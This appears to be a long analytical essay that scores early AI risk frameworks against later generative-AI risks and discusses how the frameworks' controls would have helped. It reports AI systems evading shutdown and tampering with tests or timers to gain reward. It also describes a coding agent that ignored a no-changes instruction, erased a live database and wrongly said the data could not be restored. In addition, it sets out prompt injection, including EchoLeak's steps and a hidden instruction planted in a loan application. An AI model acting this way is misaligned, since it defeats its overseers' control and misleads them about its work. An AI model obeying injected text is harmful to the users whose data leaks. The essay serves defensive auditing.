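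A score of 98% was informative when the worst error was showing a user the answer to somebody else's question. With a language model, the remaining 2% might be slightly wrong baggage sizes or dangerous medical advice, and an average doesn't distinguish between them. In the November framework, as Morrison Foerster summarised it, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This is the right addition, but rare events also take the most testing to find.

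**The approval before release.** The 2018 plan requires new tests whenever the chatbot changes, but a language model can turn out to have abilities that its developer had not measured, even when the software stays the same. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised an existing GPT-3 model's score from 17.7% to 78.7%. A developer who had tested the model only without the phrase would have concluded that it was poor at such problems.

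Users who make discoveries like this can also get a company's chatbot to do things far outside its purpose. In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in California got its ChatGPT-based sales assistant to write computer code. The code did no harm, and the dealer's staff could hardly have been expected to test whether a car sales assistant could program.

Some of the old plan is worth keeping. The 600 scripts would still show whether the model gets the baggage policy wrong, and running them again after each update from the supplier would catch many new faults. The airline could also restore the strongest feature of the 2018 design, its closed list of outputs, for the subjects where mistakes do the most harm. The language model would interpret the customer's message but choose from approved answers about refunds and medical questions. This would make the chatbot less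 helpful, which may frustrate customers whose problem is not on the list.

### Scores on the seven rows

The frameworks did badly on these rows even when they discussed something nearby.

| Row | Closest passage in the six frameworks | Scores above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | IIA: human errors of logic may enter the technology | None |
| Weapons knowledge | PwC: autonomous weapons may kill large numbers of people | None |
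| Dangerous or hateful content | IIA: divisive advertisements on Facebook | None |
| Abusive sexual images | None | None |
| Intellectual property | Microsoft and Harvard: theft of a model; KPMG: disputes over what a system has learned | Microsoft and Harvard 2, KPMG 1 |
| Help for attackers | McKinsey: criminals can build false identities from company data | None |
| Environmental impact | None | None |

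KPMG has no score on the other six rows, for the same reason as on privacy and bias. The other frameworks score 0 unless the table gives another score. PwC's autonomous weapons are machines that kill, while the row covers a person who learns from a model how to make a weapon. People, not AI, wrote the Facebook advertisements in the IIA's example. In McKinsey's example, criminals exploit data that a company collected for its AI, but the AI does not help them.

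The Microsoft and Harvard catalogue anticipated one of the seven risks, counting a score of 2 or higher as anticipation. None of the other documents scored that high on any risk for which they could be scored.

### Confabulation

A loan model can be badly wrong about a borrower, but a language model can also support a wrong answer with an invented court case. Its training rewards plausible text, and an invented reference may look just like a real one. The IIA's warning about errors of logic doesn't cover this, because it can happen without a programmer making a mistake. ISACA's test may even make matters worse, because a confabulated answer often does seem appropriate for the question, which is why people believe it.

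The best-known legal case is less clear as evidence than it first appears. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline's chatbot had told Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him, but the tribunal disagreed.

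Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's launch, and the tribunal did not explain in its ruling how the software worked. The chatbot may have been an older system with an outdated stored answer. The case shows that a company can be liable for its chatbot's false statements, whatever the technology. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal did not accept that Moffatt should have checked one part of the airline's website against another.

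Deloitte's Australian firm provided a much clearer example in 2025. The Australian government had paid it about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o and refunded the last instalment of its fee.

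Deloitte, like KPMG and PwC, is one of the four largest accounting firms, and reviewing other organisations' systems is a large part of its business. Somebody could have prevented the failure without any new kind of control by looking up every reference before publication, which would have taken a few hours at most. The early frameworks gave auditors no particular reason to do this because they had not described software that invents its sources.

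### Intellectual property

Siva Kumar and colleagues anticipated the part of this row about exposed trade secrets. They described how an attacker can send a model many queries and use the answers to build a working copy. A trained model is usually a trade secret, so this earns a 2. A stricter scorer could argue that the row is about what models do with other people's work and give it a 0.

The risk they described is now serious for developers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own models. KPMG gets a 1 for its point about who owns what a system has learned.

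None of the frameworks anticipated the larger dispute over the books, pictures and articles used for training. Early controls were written for companies training models on their own records, where copyright seldom arises. Language models need far more text than any one company owns. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works. The settlement received final approval in July 2026.

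Despite its size, the settlement covered only how Anthropic had obtained the books, because the judge had found that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use under American law. In November 2025, a German court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. A company that rents a model has little influence over either problem, but it can ask the supplier to cover its legal costs, and it can check important texts for copied passages before publishing them.

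### Help for attackers

The security passages in the early frameworks are about protecting AI systems. The IIA, for example, wanted to defend opaque algorithms from "outside, malevolent forces". It did not consider that attackers might use AI to write a convincing email or find a weak point in a company's network.

By late 2026 they were doing so regularly. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to the news site CyberScoop, the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought access to stronger models from illicit resellers. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

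The centre's assessment of the early frameworks is more favourable than their scores. KPMG's matrix has 18 controls for security management and for identity and access management, and the IIA told auditors to check whether their organisations were ready to respond to an attack. A company that followed this advice would have been harder to break into, even though neither framework explained why the number of attackers would grow. It might still have been too slow, because monthly security updates, however well documented, no longer protect a company if attackers can exploit a known weakness within hours.

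### Weapons, hateful content and sexual images

The developer of a general-purpose model usually has more control over these three risks than the companies that rent it. For example, a bank that gives its employees a language model depends on the developer to have removed or blocked knowledge of how to grow a virus, a risk the bank did not face with its loan-scoring formula.

Evidence on the weapons risk comes mainly from tests. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) compared models with expert virologists on practical questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while the experts averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons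 of mass destruction. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and manual skill, so a test score can't show how much the danger has increased. But the models are clearly capable enough for the risk to belong on a list of AI risks.

Hateful content has already caused public incidents. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler in posts on X. The company apologised and blamed an update that had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. Private conversations may be a harder problem for an ordinary company. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The figure does not measure harm done by the model, and some of these people may have received good advice. But at this scale, many people will have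 even a rare kind of conversation, and users will bring serious personal problems to a general-purpose tool.

The worst known case involving sexual images also involved Grok. Around the start of 2026, users of X had it edit photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that seemed to show children. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation into X in January.

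Testing Grok's photo-editing feature against its intended use would have missed this, because the feature was meant to edit photographs as users asked, and it did. Testers would have needed a list of unacceptable outcomes as well as acceptable ones, and would have had to try improper requests. Jailbreaks add to the problem, but many of Grok's users seem not to have needed them.

### Environmental cost

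None of the six frameworks mentioned the electricity or water that AI would use. A loan-scoring formula runs on an ordinary computer, so it would have used too little of either to interest an auditor. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's consumption, and expected the amount to more than double by 2030. AI accounts for only part of that electricity use but is a main reason for its growth.

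It is easy to exaggerate how much electricity a company uses when it only rents a model. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, a million requests take 240 kilowatt-hours, about as much as an average American home uses in eight days. Google's figure excludes training, and agents can use far more on long tasks. Electricity will still be a minor concern for most companies that write letters and summaries with a language model, but it is a major one for developers and the towns where they build data centres.

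## Did they foresee attacks written in ordinary language?

None of the six frameworks warned that someone could attack an AI system by writing to it in ordinary language. The Microsoft and Harvard catalogue came closest, scoring 1 on instruction attacks, the row that covers jailbreaks and prompt injection. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, where someone else hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the user's model reads.

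| Framework | Closest passage | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| IIA | Outsiders may deliberately misuse an organisation's AI | 0 |
| KPMG | Protect the system's "learning"; carry out red-team reviews | – |
| ISACA | The names of COBIT's security objectives | 0 |
| McKinsey | AI features in a vendor's software may have hidden weaknesses | 0 |
| PwC | AI systems may be "hijacked" | 0 |
| Microsoft and Harvard | A crafted query can turn a system to a different task | 1 |

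The IIA, McKinsey and PwC warned about misuse in terms so general that they applied equally to a stolen password. A manager reading those warnings at the time would have had no reason to test what happens when a customer argues with a chatbot. A more generous scorer could still give each of the three a 1, since a jailbreak is a kind of misuse.

### The attacks they did describe

None of the seven risks in the IIA's first paper is an attack, and the paper's call to protect AI from outsiders is very general. The IIA went a little further in the second paper, suggesting "what if" analyses to find out whether anyone could use a company's AI for malicious or criminal purposes. Such analyses are a good habit, but they only work if a participant thinks of the attack.

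KPMG rated most of its security risks as low in AI specificity. This was reasonable for a bot that copied invoices, because an attacker would probably target its password or infect its server with malware. KPMG's control to protect the system's "learning" was more specific to AI. It addressed the risk that an attacker might tamper with what a system had learned and so change how it treated everyone afterwards. A prompt injection doesn't change what the model has learned, so an auditor who compares the model with the approved version will find nothing wrong.

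KPMG also calls for red-team reviews, in which testers attack a system as an enemy would. Neither that control nor this call mentions a user's words. KPMG would score 0 on those two passages, but it is unscored here for the same reason as on privacy and bias.

PwC gave the example of someone altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a 30 mph speed limit. McKinsey Quarterly described a hypothetical adversary feeding disinformation to a military AI system. The second example resembles prompt injection in that the harm comes through material the system reads, but prompt injection works by inserting instructions rather than false facts.

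ISACA's white paper describes no attacks. Help Net Security's *Better security needed to harness the positive potential of AI* reported that the members ISACA surveyed that year worried about social engineering. They meant the use of AI to deceive people, not prompt injection, in which a person deceives the AI.

### The Microsoft and Harvard list

Siva Kumar and colleagues list eleven deliberate attacks in their catalogue and note that in seven of them the attacker does not break the usual rules on access.

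| Attack | Example in the catalogue | Breaks access rules? | Likeness to an instruction attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input | Noise on a normal X-ray makes a system call it abnormal | No | Partial: the input causes an error but gives no order |
| Corrupted training data | False records change half of patients' doses of a blood thinner by about 75% | No | Slight: the attack works only through training |
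| Recovery of private features | Researchers rebuild a face from a name and access to the model | No | Slight: careful queries draw out secrets |
| Membership test | Researchers predict which procedure a patient had | No | Slight, for the same reason |
| Model theft | Researchers copy a credit-risk model with 1,150 queries in ten minutes | No | Slight, for the same reason |
| Reprogramming | A system that sorts images counts squares instead | No | Strong: the input changes the task |
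| Misleading physical object | Patterned sunglasses defeat face recognition | No | Partial: the attacker plants something for the system to perceive |
| Dishonest provider | A supplier recovers a customer's training data | Yes | None |
| Tampered model | A model in a public library does not match its makers' digital fingerprint | Yes | None |
| Backdoor | A sticker makes a system read a stop sign as a speed limit | Yes | Partial: an input sets it off, but the attacker must first train the model |
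| Software flaw | A corrupt image exploits a bug in supporting software | Yes | None |

Siva Kumar and colleagues explained the seven "no" entries in the original version of the catalogue. An attacker who alters an image needs no special privileges and submits it as a legitimate user would. "Technologically, it feels like the attacker is not misusing the system", they wrote. This was their most far-sighted point, because it applies equally to jailbreaks. An auditor who took it seriously in 2019 would have stopped treating a report of no unauthorized access as evidence that nobody had attacked the model.

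The sunglasses attack and the reprogrammed image sorter each share one feature with prompt injection. The person wearing the sunglasses changes what the face-recognition system's camera captures without touching the system itself. The person who reprograms the image sorter changes its task. A prompt injection changes a system's task by changing only what the system takes in, and no entry in the catalogue combines these two features.

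The catalogue also listed an attack in ordinary language but classed it as corruption of training data. Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after it began posting racist messages. Siva Kumar and colleagues explained that Tay learned from its conversations, so abusive users corrupted its later conversations. Press reports at the time described a simpler trick that needed no training, in which users told Tay to repeat whatever they wrote next, and it did. Microsoft could have learned from Tay that users can attack a system just by giving it instructions, although in 2019 few companies had a system that would follow instructions much more complicated than that.

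### How close was reprogramming?

The example of counting squares comes from a 2018 paper by Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein. They started with a model trained to label photographs. They put a small picture of some squares in the middle of a larger pattern, and decided that the model's label for one kind of fish would mean one square, the label for another kind would mean two, and so on. Then they repeatedly adjusted the pattern, using the model's internal numbers, until the labels matched the counts. The paper ends with a hypothetical criminal use, in which a spammer gets an online photo service to solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

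Like reprogramming, a jailbreak uses an input to make a model do something its maker did not want, and neither requires a stolen password. But reprogramming took mathematical skill and, in that experiment, access to the model's internals, while many jailbreaks need only a persistent user who can write. NCC Group's *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* describes reprogramming as a way to take over a model's computing power for another task, whereas the main worries about a jailbreak are what the model will explain or produce, such as instructions for a weapon.

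The gap is clearest in the recommended response. One of two companion guides that Microsoft published for its engineers in the same month as the catalogue, by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), covers the severity of attacks. Its example of reprogramming attributes the attack to weak access controls and treats closing the abuser's account as the remedy. AI companies do close the accounts of people who jailbreak their models, but in a prompt injection the account belongs to the victim rather than the attacker.

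The other guide, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), comes closer to the later problem. It mentions conversational bots that attackers manipulate into trolling harmless users, and it tells engineers to ask whether an attacker could embarrass a company by forcing its product "to carry out specific actions". The guides are not among the six frameworks, and adding them would not raise the score, because they mention the danger without explaining how an attacker could do this with words. The catalogue scores 1 for the general idea that a query can change a system's task. A scorer who thinks the square-counting experiment is close enough could defend a 2.

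### Instructions and data in one text

Most software keeps instructions and data separate. Some websites did not, and attackers discovered in the 1990s that these sites would run a database command typed into a form that asked for a name. The standard remedy is to send the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command.

A language model has no such separation. The company's instructions, the user's question and any documents the software has looked up all reach the model as one sequence of text. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give the company's instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency that nothing in the software enforces. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for databases.

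Refusals are also learned tendencies. A developer trains a model on many examples of requests it should refuse, and the model usually refuses similar requests too. A jailbreak succeeds if the user finds a version of the request that the training did not cover, perhaps by presenting it as fiction or spreading it over a long conversation.

In the lending office, for example, an applicant could add a line in white type to a loan application, telling any AI that reads it to describe the applicant as reliable. The loan officer would not see the line, but the language model would process it with the rest of the application. The older loan-scoring formula is immune to this attack because it accepts only a number in the income field.

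Marshall and colleagues advised engineers to define a "well-formed input" for each model and decide what to do with anything else. That works for an income field, but nearly any sentence is a well-formed input to a language model, including the one the applicant hid.

The usual security checks don't help much either. A malware scanner looks for harmful code, and the hidden line contains none. Access controls don't block the line, because the loan officer is allowed to open the application and the model is allowed to read it for the officer. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* now acknowledges that the company's older way of analysing threats evolved around software with predictable inputs and outputs, and that generative AI and agents break many of its assumptions.

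In 2019, Marshall and colleagues called corrupted training data the greatest security threat in machine learning and told engineers to assume that an attacker had already tampered with theirs. With a small extension to cover whatever a model reads after training, this principle would have come close to describing prompt injection.

### From a joke to EchoLeak

In September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples in which a line of text made GPT-3 ignore its instructions, and the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an attack on databases. Within days, Twitter users were using the technique to make a bot that promoted remote work post absurd statements. In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed that the instructions could also come from a web page, so an attacker did not need to interact with the model directly.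 This was less than three and a half years after the Microsoft and Harvard catalogue, but researchers had already found in 2019 that strange strings of words could steer GPT-2.

A much more serious case involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published a weakness it called EchoLeak, which worked roughly like this:

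1. An attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. They are worded as if for a human reader, which gets them past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a related subject. Copilot searches for useful material and retrieves the email along with confidential files.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and adds confidential information to the web address of an image in its answer.
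4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the information in it, to the attacker.

The employee did not have to click anything or even open the email. Microsoft rated the weakness 9.3 out of 10 for severity, fixed it before Aim published the details, and said it knew of no affected customers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence of what an attacker could have done, but no theft is known.

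McKinsey warned that AI features in a vendor's software could interact with a customer's data and create "hidden vulnerabilities that hackers might exploit", which is a good description of where EchoLeak arose. That warning earned points in the row for suppliers, but it earns none here because it does not explain how the hackers would get in.

### How often the attacks work

Anthropic tested its browser assistant in August 2025 against 123 cases of prompt injection. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a different browser test, and still called this a meaningful risk.

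A low rate is less reassuring if the attacker can try again. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that Anthropic published on the model's abilities and risks, includes a test by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and each attempt independent, the formula for repeated tests of the airline's chatbot would give

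1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 38% for ten attempts

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% for a hundred attempts

The measured figure for a hundred attempts is much lower, which suggests that some scenarios hold up well even against a persistent attacker. A company would want to know which ones, but it can't tell from an average.

Defences against jailbreaks have improved too. In early 2025, Anthropic added separate models that check Claude's inputs and outputs. On 10,000 test prompts, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. The checks increased computing use by about 24% and made Claude refuse harmless requests slightly more often. Anthropic then invited the public to try to jailbreak a demonstration version, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels.

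Defenders' own figures may understate how often attacks succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of them, the original tests had found attack success rates close to zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. All of these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may resist better. But newer models also need testing against adapted attacks, because real attackers will adapt too.

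### Would the 2018 controls have helped?

Three kinds of control from the early frameworks bear on a case like EchoLeak: logs, limits on access and red-team reviews.

Logging would have helped a company investigate the theft but not stop it, because the information would have left within seconds. The IIA wanted audit trails that showed what an AI system had decided and why. ISACA, following COBIT, wanted companies to capture source information and trace each record to the event that produced it. For EchoLeak, that event is the arrival of the email. If a log listed every document Copilot retrieved for each answer, an investigator could find the email, then any other employees whose assistants had retrieved it. A log of only questions and answers would be much less useful. Recording why a system made a decision is also hard, because a model's explanation of an answer may not mention the text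 that influenced it.

**Least privilege**, the most useful of the three, means giving each account only the access it needs. The IIA told auditors to evaluate access policies and test access controls, and KPMG had 13 controls for identity and access management. In 2018 a company would normally have applied the rule to people and to fixed programs. But an assistant that helps with all of an employee's work needs access to nearly everything the employee can open. The rule would therefore have protected colleagues' files but not the employee's own, which could be sensitive if the employee were, for example, a finance director.

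NCC Group takes the principle further. It advises designers to treat a language model as a potential attacker and deny it anything they would not give an attacker, especially if it handles outside material. In the lending office, a model that can only read one application and draft a letter can do little more harm than writing a misleading summary. The danger is much greater if the model can also search old emails and load images from the internet. Willison made a similar point in June 2025, warning against combining private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. EchoLeak needed all three, so blocking outside images would have closed that route even if Copilot had still followed the email's instructions.

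Such limits make an assistant less useful, though perhaps only slightly. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues had one model plan the steps from the user's request alone, while another read the untrusted material but could not use any tools. Their system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. It can still be misled about facts, for example by a false statement in an email.

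Red-teaming could have exposed the problem before an attacker found it. Aim's researchers did essentially what KPMG had recommended, although they were outsiders testing a supplier's product. A 2018 red team would mostly have looked for weak passwords and unpatched servers, so it would have needed new instructions and people skilled at persuasion.

Testing would also have required many attempts. In a public competition in 2025, participants made 1.8 million prompt injection attempts against 22 AI agents, and a little over 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. At that average rate, a tester who tried 20 attacks would have a roughly even chance of finding nothing. An auditor should therefore ask how many attacks the team tried, whether it adapted them to the system's defences, and whether it repeated them after the supplier last changed the model.

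## Did they foresee systems that act on their own?

Two of the six early frameworks addressed systems that act on their own. The other four dealt with software that produces a score or an answer and leaves the rest to people. KPMG offered controls for software that acts through its own account, but said little about why a system would misbehave. Siva Kumar and colleagues, in their Microsoft and Harvard catalogue, explained how a system can pursue its goal in ways that nobody wanted, but offered no controls.

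On the yardstick, these risks fall under harmful autonomous action, meaning damage from a step nobody approved, and departure from intent.

| Framework | Closest passage | Harmful autonomous action | Departure from intent |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| IIA | Accidents with security robots | 1 | 0 |
| KPMG | Controls for bots, including forbidden behaviours | 3 | 1 |
| ISACA | A definition of AI as agents that pursue goals | 0 | 0 |
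| McKinsey | Operators who fail to overrule a machine in time | 1 | 0 |
| PwC | Physical harm, up to mass killing by autonomous weapons | 1 | 0 |
| Microsoft and Harvard | Side effects and reward hacking | 2 | 2 |

KPMG has a score on both rows, though not on privacy or confabulation, because its paper specifies the relevant controls. Its 1 for departure from intent is debatable. A list of forbidden behaviours implies that a system might do something its owner doesn't want, but doesn't explain why it would. A more generous scorer could give KPMG a 3 based on the rollback control and its warning that a system's learning may lead to dangerous results.

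The IIA gets its point for discussing robots in its third paper. Alongside the accidents, the paper reported a proposal by academics to fit robots with an "ethical black box", a recorder like those in aircraft. It would store a robot's decisions, the basis for them, its movements and its sensor readings. This is a good idea for any system that acts, and the transcripts that developers now keep of an agent's work serve much the same purpose. But the IIA did not turn the proposal into an audit procedure. Its procedures for opaque algorithms, also known as black boxes, only require auditors to check that the people responsible can explain them.

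McKinsey's passage about operators implies that a machine will do damage if nobody intervenes, but it explains only how the operator contributes to the accident. In *Where AI risks arise and how to control for them*, the closest entry to a system departing from its intended behavior is model instability, which is about accuracy. ISACA gets no credit on this question because none of its risks concerns an action that the goal-seeking agents it describes might take.

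### KPMG's controls for bots

KPMG (2017) presented its matrix to auditors in a November slide deck that also cited work by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues on levels of automation. Their scale, published in 2000, has ten levels. At the lowest level, a person does everything. In the middle, the computer carries out its own suggestion if a person approves, and at the highest level it decides everything and ignores the person. The scale is more useful to an auditor than the IIA's ranking of machines by how closely they resemble a mind, because it measures how much a person still decides. But it applies to a task that is already defined, while an agent also works out which steps the task requires.

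The bots of 2018 were simple, but some ranked quite high on that scale. A bot that copied invoices into a payment system could run all night without anyone approving each entry. Because it worked through programs made for people, it needed a username and password, and companies had to decide whose account it would use. If it used an employee's account, the log would list that employee as entering invoices at three in the morning, and the bot might keep the employee's access long after the work required it.

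KPMG's controls answer practical problems of this kind. Most of them adapt rules that companies already had for their staff.

| KPMG's control | Purpose with a rule-following bot | Use with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A unique account with a human owner | Shows which bot acted and who is responsible | Carries over, but an agent that starts other agents needs an account for each |
| Access only for the intended transaction | Keeps an invoice bot out of the payroll | Carries over well to narrow jobs, less well to general office work |
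| Periodic access reviews | Remove access the bot no longer needs | Carry over, but must be more frequent if an agent's tasks change daily |
| Forbidden behaviours | Rule out actions the bot must never take | Carry over if software blocks the action; a written instruction is weaker |
| An emergency stop | Halts a bot that repeats an error | Carries over if someone notices in time and the agent cannot interfere |

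KPMG also warned about systems that choose their own computing resources, which is the closest its paper comes to describing a modern agent. Ordinary bots of the time ran on whatever machine somebody had given them, but an agent with access to a company's cloud account can rent more servers, run up a large bill, or start other agents that aren't in anyone's inventory.

The access controls still work for agents because they don't depend on predicting what the software will do. An auditor can read a bot's rules and work out every step it might take, but can't feasibly do this for an agent. An agent that chooses among ten tools at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. If none of the ten tools can make a payment, though, no sequence of them can either, so the auditor needs to check only ten permissions.

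This argument is incomplete because permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose an agent in the bank's lending office may read loan applications and send emails. Both permissions are reasonable if it has to ask applicants for missing documents, but together they allow it to send one applicant's bank statements to another. Accountants have long dealt with a similar problem by stopping the same employee from both registering a supplier and paying it. The bank could allow the agent to email only the address on the application it has open.

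The harder problem is defining "intended". An invoice bot handles one kind of transaction, so its owner can list exactly what access it needs. Nobody can write that list in advance for an agent that helps a manager with whatever comes up. The company can give the agent broad access and accept the risk, or give it narrow access and have it ask for more. The requests soon become tiresome, and a manager who has approved 50 sensible ones may not read the next one carefully.

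### The emergency stop

A stop button suits a bot, because a bot usually fails by repeating an error until somebody intervenes. But an agent can do its worst damage in a single step. Even when the damage builds up gradually, an agent that acts every two seconds will take another 300 actions if its owner needs ten minutes to notice the problem and react.

Companies doubted their control over AI systems even before they had agents. PwC's *With AI's great power comes great responsibility* (2019) reports a survey of nearly 1,000 executives and other decision makers, conducted from May to September of that year. Globally, 65% were not confident that they could detect and shut down a malfunctioning AI system, compared with 81% in India. The question combines detection and shutdown, and detection is probably harder because most companies can disable an account within minutes once they know which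 one.

KPMG's control also works only if the software doesn't interfere with the button. That was safe to assume of a bot, which has no rule for doing so. In May 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 had disabled a shutdown script in 7 of 100 test runs, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. The model could edit the script because it was on the computer the model was using. A company can avoid this by putting the stop somewhere the agent can't access, for example in the system that issues its passwords. Withdrawing the passwords prevents the agent from opening anything, though it may keep running for a while.

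Stopping an agent halfway through a job can itself cause problems. If it has moved 4,000 of 10,000 customer records to a new system, neither system has all the records. The stop procedure therefore needs a tested way to undo unfinished work.

### Reward hacking and side effects

Siva Kumar and colleagues described both failures for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. They classed both as failures that produce "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The system pursues the reward as specified, but that reward is wrong or incomplete.

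Their example of a side effect is a cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in the way. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the box and loses 0.01 for each step. The direct route takes five steps and knocks over the vase, while the route around it takes eight:

direct route: 1 − (5 × 0.01) = 0.95

route around the vase: 1 − (8 × 0.01) = 0.92

The robot learns to take the direct route because its reward does not account for the vase. A penalty of 0.10 for breaking the vase cuts that route's value to 0.85, so the robot goes around. But the designer must think beforehand of the vase and everything else in the room that someone would mind losing.

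Reward hacking occurs when the measure a system is trained to maximize differs from what its designer wants. Siva Kumar and colleagues pointed readers to a long public list of cases. In a well-known one, OpenAI trained a system in 2016 to score points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

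Few companies in 2019 used reinforcement learning, so an auditor could reasonably have skipped both entries. They matter much more now that developers use reinforcement learning to train language models to complete tasks. In programming, developers often reward a model when its code passes a set of tests, and the model can sometimes earn the reward by tampering with the tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for example, it altered the timer instead.

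The catalogue's explanation fits these cases almost without change, so it scores 2 on both rows. Siva Kumar and colleagues left out remedies on the grounds that defences depend on the particular system. That is a fair reason, but a general control would still have helped, such as keeping the tests where the system cannot edit them. KPMG's rule on access would do this, though KPMG did not write it with cheating in mind. In 2019, a company could have found the explanation in the catalogue and most of the controls in KPMG's document.

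### PwC's "rogue" and "malevolent" AI

PwC appears to have gone further than either. *Artificial Intelligence you can trust*, an undated web page from its Australian firm, lists "Risk of AI going 'rogue'" and "Inability to control malevolent AI" under the heading of control. If these phrases date from before 2020, they would be the firms' plainest warning about autonomous systems.

No dated text places the page's original entries before 2020. The page promotes a toolkit that PwC launched in July 2019 and links to the practical guide of the same year, so its present version can't be older than that. The October 2019 report by PwC in India has the same six risk headings, including control, but its chart gives only the headings. By July 2021 PwC had changed the wording, and *AI you can trust* (2021) has "Detecting rogue AI and unintended consequences" and no longer mentions malevolence. The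 original entries were probably written between the India report and *AI you can trust*, and may well be from 2019. Neither "rogue" nor "malevolence" appears in PwC's practical guide, which is the framework being scored.

Counting the web page would raise PwC's score on departure from intent only from 0 to 1, because the entries don't explain how an AI system would go rogue or what a company should do about it. The only advice under the heading is PwC's general view that AI "should have organisation-wide oversight with clearly-identified risks and controls".

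The Indian report shows more clearly that when PwC wrote about control in 2019, it was mostly concerned with what other people might do. Its section on controlling AI gave the examples of fraudsters who imitated a chief executive's voice and University of Melbourne researchers who identified patients in an anonymised health dataset. Elsewhere, PwC warned that a system might suddenly behave out of line with its purpose because people or other AI systems had tampered with it. None of these cases describes a system that goes wrong while doing its own job.

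"Malevolent" was also an unhelpful word for a manager deciding what to look for, because it suggests ill will, and a broken vase or a boat going in circles can be explained without that. The 2021 wording still gives no method, but it is better because a company can at least work on detection, and because PwC put it next to "unintended consequences".

### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit that writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary language. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it then ran commands that erased the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and that Lemkin could not restore the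 data, but he tried and succeeded.

KPMG's limit on access would have prevented this, because the agent could have written and tested code on a copy of the database without permission to erase the live one. Lemkin had in effect set a forbidden behaviour, but only as text in the conversation, which the software did not enforce. An emergency stop would have come too late, because such commands take seconds. The data was saved by restoring a stored earlier version, the same principle as the rollback KPMG had proposed for models that learn the wrong thing.

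The 2018 controls would therefore have been enough if anyone had applied them. Replit sells its agent largely to people who are not programmers and have no IT department to set permissions for them, so the product has to include these protections. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test and live databases, a precaution large companies were taking long before KPMG's paper.

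### Four break-ins during tests

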